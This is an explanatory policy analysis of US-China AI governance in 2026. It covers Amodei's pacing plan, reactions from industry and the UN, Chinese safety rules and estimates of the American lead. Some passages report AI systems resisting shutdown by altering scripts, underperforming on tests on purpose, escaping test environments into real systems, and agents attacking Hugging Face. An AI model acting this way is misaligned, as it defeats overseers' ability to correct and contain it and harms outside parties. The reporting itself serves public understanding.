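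The third step mainly concerned China. Amodei wrote that "Global pacing will require cooperation with China", as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express critical of the essay, reports that he described four levels of agreement, each harder than the one before. The first was a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons. The second would require tests of powerful models before release, covering hacking, biology and whether the models behave as intended. The third was a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The fourth was a full pause, which he considered unlikely because neither side could easily check on the other, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s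 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei hoped that Trump and Xi would agree on the biological weapons ban at their summit, but he expected the speed limit to be "very difficult" because of the military incentives to keep advancing. *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports both remarks and calls it "national suicide" to rely on an enemy's promise.

Trump's stated refusal to slow down rules out the speed limit. But neither that refusal nor his stated worry about secrets is a strong objection to a ban on AI help with biological weapons, which would not require either country to slow down or hand over technology.

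### Support from the rest of the industry

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote on X, and he promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok model, wrote that Amodei was "right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported him, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

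Musk heavily qualified his support by adding that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face that had alarmed Amodei, and neither would the government's reviews before release. Altman's post did not mention China. Trump could therefore learn from these endorsements that his country's most prominent AI executives wanted more caution, but very little about which agreement with Beijing they would accept.

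Employees had called for international action before their bosses did. More than 1,300 people, from every American company working on frontier models, signed an open letter asking the government to support an "international effort" to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown and one that governments could meet before they trusted each other.

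Trump rejected the campaign on 14 September. He called it a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reported, and he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The question was fair, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and strict rules can suit a large company that can afford to follow them. But self-interest doesn't explain why more than a thousand employees signed the letter, or why Coxon left before his shares vested. According to Alberto, Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

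### The Security Council, 23 September

The day before Xi came to the White House, France convened a UN Security Council session on AI. According to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control. These were the less ambitious parts of his September plan, without its limit on the speed of AI development. He also promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe.

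Altman was gloomier about the danger. "We could lose control of the future to AI," he told the council. He said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments had to shape them. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) also reports that he warned against "blind optimism" and "doomerism" and promised a "middle path". He clearly favoured international cooperation, but his quoted remarks include no proposal as concrete as Amodei's ban on biological weapons.

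Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had a more practical reason to value Chinese technology. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. He concluded that the world needed open-source AI "more than ever". This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's conclusion, since safeguards that make a model harder to misuse can also make it less useful to the victim of an attack.

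The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had warned visitors to the General Assembly about "killer robots" the previous day. He had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI without guardrails "can also be weaponized", according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. In August 2025 the General Assembly had voted to create a global forum on AI and an independent scientific panel. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told the 2026 session that no member of the council could contain the threat alone. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would use its 2027 leadership of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global standards.

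Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, opposed this, saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure", and that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". His argument is stronger against a permanent regulator than against an exchange of knowledge, since governments that do not understand a technology have good reason to share what they know. Kratsios accepted this to some extent, and wanted the UN to help countries share good practice and build their own expertise. But he addressed the offer to American "allies and partners", which excludes China.

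### The case against restraint in Washington

Before the summit, lawmakers also urged Trump to pursue an AI safety framework with Xi, the Los Angeles Times reported. The term could mean anything from a statement of principles to a treaty with inspections. Congress had not agreed on AI rules even for American companies. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican involved in the stalled Senate talks, said on 29 September that he hoped to "move forward" after the November elections. Trump could therefore refuse a deal with Beijing without defying any law that Congress had passed or was about to pass.

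House Speaker Mike Johnson made the simplest argument against restraint when he warned about losing the race to China. American rules bind only American companies, he reasoned, so Chinese companies would keep going and eventually take the lead. He wasn't against all rules, though, and wanted "the right balance" between innovation and oversight.

Amodei also took this danger seriously, and argued that American companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese laboratories were free to advance. In an interview with CBS News on 13 September, he called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" of his proposal, according to Reuters' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. Johnson saw the danger as a reason to avoid heavy regulation, while Amodei saw it as a reason to restrict China's chips and eventually negotiate. ChinaTalk's more recent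 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, disputes their shared premise, arguing that Chinese developers rely so much on following American ones that a slower United States could probably keep its lead.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products, the Associated Press reported. On that view, governments have little to negotiate because the developer can deal with the problem. That view fits a chatbot that gives bad advice, which the company can fix, better than it fits the case of Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer and had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

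Neither man's doubts about the danger amount to hostility towards China. Huang was calmer about AI than Amodei, and he also had more to gain from dealing with Beijing, because Nvidia sells the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China. At the White House lunch on 29 September, Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on Trump's left. The guests included both supporters and critics of slower AI development, so Trump could find an executive to support almost any policy he chose.

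Trump's own officials also disagreed about whether to regulate AI and how far to go, according to the Los Angeles Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured caution and modest voluntary guardrails, and his view had shaped recent policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, opposed a slowdown. Judging by the discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, his reply to Amodei seems to have relied on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts award damages after the harm, and victims in other countries may struggle to collect them.

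The disagreement was mostly about American rules, and Bessent was not the administration's dove on China. He proposed the incident channel, but he also said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead in AI, according to The New Indian Express. He apparently saw no conflict between wanting the United States to win and wanting to warn China about accidents.

### Asking for cooperation and a lead

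Anthropic has explained more fully than OpenAI how it can want both cooperation on safety and an American lead. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, the theft of models and unauthorised distillation.

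The two requests are consistent if having a lead makes it safe to slow down. A country two years ahead can spend six months on testing and still be ahead. Anthropic has also argued, in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Amodei thought that widening the gap over three to five years would give both governments more room to negotiate limits. On this view, chip controls help build a lead that is partly a bargaining position.

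The timing is a problem because Amodei expected dangerous swarms within 6 to 12 months, but the wider lead that would help the negotiations would take years. He can reply that the first two steps of his plan do not depend on China, and that the narrow agreements could come early. The speed limit would still probably arrive well after the period he feared most.

China would also have to accept the arrangement. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised the same difficulty more neutrally, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's compute. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. The American companies left themselves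 open to the objection when Amodei and Altman told the Security Council that no single country should hold the power of AI.

The New Indian Express article tests Amodei's plan against a mathematical model of a two-player race, developed by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's prize, the harm from losing control and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up, which Amodei wants to prevent with export controls. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and cutting its supply of chips does not increase that fear.

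If the model is right, evidence of danger would do more to persuade Beijing than a chip shortage would. By the article's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with China. A model this simple can't show which matters more, partly because a chip shortage may slow a follower that doesn't want to stop. But it suggests that sharing incident data could be more useful to Amodei's plan than the space he gave it implies.

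OpenAI's position is similar but less developed, because Altman endorsed pacing but did not publish a comparable plan for Beijing. Amodei repeated both of his requests after the summit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised the White House for the incident channel.

### What the public thought

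Many people outside the AI industry were also concerned about AI. In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, reported by KSL, 73% of respondents were worried about the companies' efforts to prevent harm, and 55% favoured a slower pace. At least 18% were therefore worried but did not say that a slowdown would be good.

An Associated Press-NORC poll in early October found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. A majority of each party's supporters chose "too fast" (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Trump's promise not to slow AI development was therefore unpopular, including with many of his own voters.

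None of these results concerns China. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want the United States to slow down alone, or only if China does the same, and Johnson's argument would matter a great deal to someone who holds the second view. A Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey is more relevant. It found that most Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, but the question was about relations in general. A person can want friendlier relations with Beijing and still agree with Trump that American companies should keep their secrets.

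## What did China want from talks on AI?

Xi raised AI in public before his closed talks with Trump on 24 September. Speaking beside Trump at the White House, he said both countries had the capability and the responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control", India TV News reported in *US, China must ensure AI develops under human control*. He had used almost the same words at an AI conference in Shanghai in July, according to the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026).

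The Chinese foreign ministry then published an account of the closed talks, which appears in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). According to this account, Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue on AI and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should "strengthen cooperation" on it. Two days later, Trump told reporters that he would rather not "integrate". The account is one side's summary, and China had an interest in making Trump sound agreeable. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), the White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

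### Did China want to leave AI alone?

Hours before those talks, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". If he meant the speed of development, he was roughly right. Neither government had signalled any intention to slow down, and Beijing saw little reason to, partly because it was behind, according to *‘Under human control’*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times.

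If he meant rules, he was wrong, because China already had rules for AI agents and was drafting more. It also wanted the United States to change its export controls.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who opposed a slowdown, said on Fox News in the week before the summit that China had "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced AI, the Associated Press reported. But when reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about this twice that week, its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, avoided a direct answer both times.

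On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, Guo said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* shows that the reporter had asked him about both the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American national security. Guo's answer may not have been a rejection of a slowdown, because in Global Times' translation he warned against "spreading threat narratives", which fits the national security claim better.

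The next day, Guo was asked about the calls to slow down AI development and how China assessed the risks. He replied that because AI was developing at "an incredible speed", countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He did not say whether China would accept a slowdown.

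State media were harsher. A China Daily editorial called the American executives' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and compared them to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes this editorial and one in Global Times, which argued that excluding China would itself increase the risk of losing control of AI. Both editorials object to China being left out, which suggests that its government had not ruled out joining.

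Yuyuantantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, came closest to stating terms. It posted that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules worked equally well on its own companies, the Associated Press reported, which would have required the Americans to go first. Sacks therefore overstated what Beijing had said in public. Chinese commentators had rejected Amodei's version of a slowdown, which came with tighter chip controls, but no official had responded to the idea of a mutual one, so whether China would have accepted it was untested.

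### What China has proposed to other countries

China's proposals to the rest of the world are mostly about spreading AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is the fullest statement of them. It has 13 points on subjects such as data centres, open-source software, training data, energy use and help for developing countries. Only the tenth is mainly about safety. It calls for prompt risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and arrangements for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. An incident channel fits the tenth point well, so Beijing could accept the American proposal of September 2026 without changing its stated policy.

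The plan calls for AI to be controllable but never describes AI escaping control. It also asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", a phrase broad enough to cover American export controls. Premier Li Qiang was more direct in July 2025, when he proposed a new international body for AI and named a shortage of chips as one of the bottlenecks, according to *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* (2025).

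That body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, now exists. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported. By then there were 38 founding members, and the foreign ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and building skills in the Global South, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

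The agreement commits the organisation to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but its planned work has little to do with preventing models from escaping human control. According to Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, the plans cover exchanges of technology, joint research and education, coordination of national strategies, and the use of AI in industry and medicine. The Associated Press reported that some observers saw the organisation as China's response to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains.

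Xi's speech in Shanghai had a similar balance. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries an AI system for weather warnings. One of his four main points was about safety, including human control of AI. He ended that point by opposing the "overstretching" of national security in AI, language Chinese officials often use about American chip controls.

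On the day of the speech, Chinese ministries issued a second plan, which covers data, computing power, open-source development and the wider use of AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### What China asks of its own developers

China's domestic AI rules initially focused on content. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce material that undermines the state. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video. These rules give the government considerable power over developers, but a chatbot that complies with all of them can still be dangerous if someone connects it to a company's servers.

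The newer rules deal with that danger more directly. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions, and users must keep the final say over its decisions. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the world's first. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes both measures and adds that China has not made a proposal like Anthropic's to place independent monitors inside AI companies.

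The most detailed Chinese document on loss of control is a non-binding technical framework. The first edition, from September 2024, said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second, a year later, considered a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle, according to The Straits Times' version of the Reuters report. In a commentary quoted by China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab called this a "major leap" in the thinking behind the framework.

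TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework warns in its preface that AI is already beginning to improve itself, and that its speed and direction could exceed what people can predict or control. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was the same, but this third edition came out on 14 September 2026, too soon after his essay to be a reply to it. The committee draws a milder conclusion, that the trend needs attention and vigilance, and it keeps innovation as the "first priority".

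The framework describes models that have altered a shutdown script to keep running, deliberately done badly on a test after realising it was one, or broken out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The committee names no company, but the last case closely matches OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The framework also acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards out of open-source models, which are China's speciality, and that developers cannot repair every copy.

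The same framework also lists American-style export controls among the safety risks, accusing "certain countries" of using them to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools.

| Document | Main subject | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Content | Not a subject |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | Development | Calls for controllable AI, with no scenario of losing control |
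| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Conduct of agents | Named as a risk that developers must manage |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | Access to AI and skills | Only a general aim of safe AI |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Technical and social risks | A governing principle, with detailed cases |

China thus addresses loss of control mostly in its documents for its own developers and much less in those for other countries. That could mean that it takes the danger seriously and would like help with it, or that it intends to handle the danger at home and wants something else from other countries.

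### The case against Chinese good faith

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argues forcefully for the second interpretation. The Council on Foreign Relations published his *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* shortly before Trump went to Beijing in May. McGuire accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to build a biological weapon. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States and sees safety talks as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up.

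McGuire's main evidence is China's complaints about chip controls at the 2024 Geneva meeting. He also points to China's record on arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions to the United States hastened the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI in the same way. He takes no reassurance from the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, because he thinks there is no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

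He adds that Chinese leaders have had no scare like the Cuban missile crisis, which pushed Washington and Moscow to set up their hotline and limit nuclear tests.

McGuire considers three ways to change Beijing's attitude. The first is to loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its promises. The second is to wait for an AI disaster bad enough to frighten everyone. He prefers the third, "maximum pressure", which means closing the gaps in the controls until the American lead, which he estimates at eight months, grows to 18 or 24. He argues that China would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own, and would fear being caught if it cheated.

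This supports Trump's suspicion of China better than it supports a refusal to talk. McGuire was willing to have a dialogue if it stayed on safety and left out export controls, and by Greer's account the first session in September met that condition. The condition may be hard to keep, because if Beijing's framework counts a shortage of chips as a safety risk, a Chinese official can sincerely raise export controls as a safety issue.

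The events of September weaken another suspicion, that Beijing would use an agreement to slow the United States down, but they don't rule it out. The heads of America's leading AI companies were publicly asking to slow down, and a government that wanted this above all should have encouraged them. Chinese state media attacked them instead. One possible explanation is that Amodei's demand for tighter chip controls threatened to hurt China more than an American slowdown would have helped it.

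### China's own reasons to worry

Singer agrees with McGuire about Geneva but says China has changed since. He considers concern about extreme risks "no longer one-sided" because of the Shanghai AI Lab's tests. He also expected Chinese models to become as capable and as dangerous as Mythos before long. Beijing has an example of the problem in one of its own companies. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Standard reported.

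Chinese officials have described the dangers of AI in practical terms. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, warned on 13 September that Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He also feared that people "with ulterior motives" would use AI against the country's political and ideological security, the Associated Press reported. An American security firm's recent discovery of AI vulnerabilities in WeChat, which much of China uses for messaging and payments, had also caused concern in the country.

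The two officials had different worries. Both governments face the risk of an agent escaping from a laboratory, and each could help the other deal with it. Chen mostly feared what Americans could do with American models, and a government with that fear might reasonably conclude that it needs better models of its own. His article is good evidence that Beijing takes powerful AI seriously, but weak evidence that it wants joint safeguards.

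Singer and McGuire both think Washington should refuse a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would ease its export controls in return for Chinese promises of stronger safety measures. Singer wrote that Washington should reject this in 2026, as it had in 2024. The exchange would be lopsided, because the United States cannot take back chips that Chinese companies have installed, while Beijing can abandon a promise at any time. Singer wanted a narrow conversation about testing for extreme risks, similar to the dialogue that McGuire would allow. Singer thought the two sides could make a useful start at once, but McGuire thinks an effective agreement is impossible until the American lead grows.

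### What would settle the dispute

Chinese speeches about human control don't show whether Beijing is sincere, since a calculating government would make them too. The domestic rules are better evidence. They began before Trump returned to office, and they burden Chinese companies without any obvious concession from Washington in return. They show that Beijing fears losing control of AI, a fear that McGuire's account does not require. But a government can fear accidents and also want chips, and it may well use talks about accidents to press for chips.

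The best test of Singer's and McGuire's views would be how China responded if the United States tightened its chip controls. Continuing to attend the AI talks would be strong evidence for Singer's view, and walking out would be strong evidence for McGuire's. In July 2024, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because Washington had sold weapons to Taiwan. It could easily use the AI dialogue in the same way because the dialogue is part of the trade negotiations.

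China's choice of delegates would also be evidence of what it wanted. Engineers who can explain how they test a model are of little use for bargaining over exports, so a Chinese team full of them would suggest an interest in safety. This would be weaker evidence than China attending talks during a quarrel, because Beijing gives up very little by sending engineers.

China could send a more credible signal by reporting an accident of its own through the incident channel before anyone else found it. British testers discovered Kimi K3's escape, so that case doesn't show whether Beijing would have reported it voluntarily. Enforcing the mandatory standard for agents could be a similar signal at home. Chinese companies compete by giving capable models away, so if regulators stopped a leading company from releasing one on safety grounds, China would give up some of its influence abroad.

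## Does the American lead make cooperation a bad bargain?

The reason Trump gave most often for refusing to work with China was the American lead in AI, which he put at between one and two years. Most public estimates from 2026 fall between three and ten months. A lead of that size is valuable and a good reason not to hand over technology, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a safety agreement, partly because a country that is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

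### How researchers turn scores into months

Researchers measure the lead by giving Chinese and American models the same benchmark tests and working out how long ago an American model first matched the best current Chinese model. The result depends a lot on which tests they choose.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare candidates who took different exams. The method places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same result on an easy one.

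Epoch AI converts points to months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and counting back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025 the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese models had about 145 points. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level on 16 April, so China was eight months behind. A rougher method gives a similar result. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154 points at the time, nine more than the best Chinese models, and Epoch AI calculates that the frontier had been gaining 14 points a year, which makes the gap nearly eight months.

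In 2026 the two methods began to give different results. Since January, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, but still eight points behind. (Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a fair stand-in for the gap between the countries.) At the old rate of progress, eight points would equal about seven months. The most likely explanation is that the frontier was moving faster, so Chinese developers roughly halved their delay without getting much closer in ability. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now", and estimated that the leading Chinese model of July was at least four months behind, and probably six.

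The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares publicly available models. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then one of the strongest Chinese models, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, did better. CAISI found it similar overall to an American model from December 2025, six months earlier, and similar at hacking to one from February, four months earlier.

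The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also estimated the gap in hacking, at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, and the seven-month figure from simulated break-ins, including a 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute trusts the seven-month figure less because it had fewer simulations than tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

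Chinese models are also uneven. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best public American models at designing web pages and other things users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government testers found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

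Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, scores them in points and does not estimate the lead in months. In October it gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, 46. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model had been only three points behind. Much of the change came from the tests, because the company had replaced several of them and now based most of the score on questions or answers that developers cannot see.

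Chinese models tend to lag further behind American ones on tests whose questions are kept private. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to *China is having another AI moment* in the Hindustan Times. He thinks Chinese developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

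The choice of test probably explains some of the more alarming headlines. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, based on scores on the LiveBench benchmark of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. An October version of the same DeepSeek model scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader. When the best models all score above 80 on a test, there is little room for their scores to differ.

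The newest estimate is also one of the lowest. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. A week earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* had reported an 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index, with the same model at 47 and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. The two estimates can both be right, because a big American release widens the gap in points overnight but doesn't change how long ago an American model reached the Chinese model's level.

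| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
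| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 points |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier | 93 days |

None of these figures supports a lead of two years. The only one above Trump's lower figure of one year is the 14 months China took to overtake GPT-4, which it did in May 2024. In June 2026, David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

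Trump could reply that outsiders can test only the models they have access to. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos, so the lead may well be longer when those are counted. He may also have seen classified estimates. But Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, and CAISI's published figures come from his own government.

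American models can lose much of their advantage when the user wants to save money. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the Artificial Analysis index at a cost of about $10 per task, but on a setting that costs about $1 it scores 35, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hindustan Times reported that GLM-5.2 ran at less than a tenth of the price of Anthropic's best public model.

### What could change the gap

Compute is the main American advantage. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the well-known Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax combined. Developers need compute for experiments as well as for training the final model, so a company that is short of it can try fewer ideas.

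Washington uses export controls to preserve this advantage, and in autumn 2026 they seemed to be working better than before. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on these rentals. Z.ai reportedly delayed new models as a result. Tom's Hardware wrote that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies also managed to curb distillation.

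Chinese chips will not make up the difference soon. Huawei's planned Ascend 950DT performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with about 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. But export controls give Chinese companies a reason to get more out of the hardware they have, and Bloomberg Intelligence attributes part of China's progress to that.

Distillation helps Chinese developers narrow the gap, but it also makes them depend on American models. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies said that Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, which supports ChinaTalk's view that the United States could probably slow down and still keep its lead.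 This argument weakens as Chinese developers do more of their own research.

The biggest unknown is how much AI will speed up AI research. In November, METR, one of the groups that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company and one kind of task, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

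If the estimate holds more widely, a lead of a given length is worth more than it used to be. A Chinese company that stays seven months behind a frontier moving at double speed lacks what would once have been 14 months of progress. By that measure, Trump's figure of a year or more is not far off, though there is no sign that he meant it that way. The lead could also grow, because the company with the best model has the best tool for building the next one. Anyone who expects this has a serious reason not to give up even a few months, but also a serious reason to fear the technology, which is why Amodei argued for slowing down.

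### Two kinds of race

Whether the American lead is an argument against cooperation depends on what each country would gain by racing. Suppose each government can choose speed or caution for its AI developers. In the illustrative numbers below, higher is better, and the American result comes first in each pair.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China is cautious | China is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US is cautious** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
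| **US is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by being fast whether China is cautious (4 instead of 3) or fast (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were cautious. Friendly talks don't change this, because each side wants to race whatever it believes about the other. An agreement would still be better for both than racing, but only if each could detect and punish cheating by the other.

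| Assurance game | China is cautious | China is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US is cautious** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US is fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the assurance game, the United States prefers to be cautious if China is cautious and to race if China races, so the two countries can end up racing simply because each suspects the other will. With these numbers, caution is the better choice for Washington if it thinks China is more likely than not to be cautious. Dialogues, incident notices and evidence of serious safety work on the other side can therefore make a difference by changing what each government expects.

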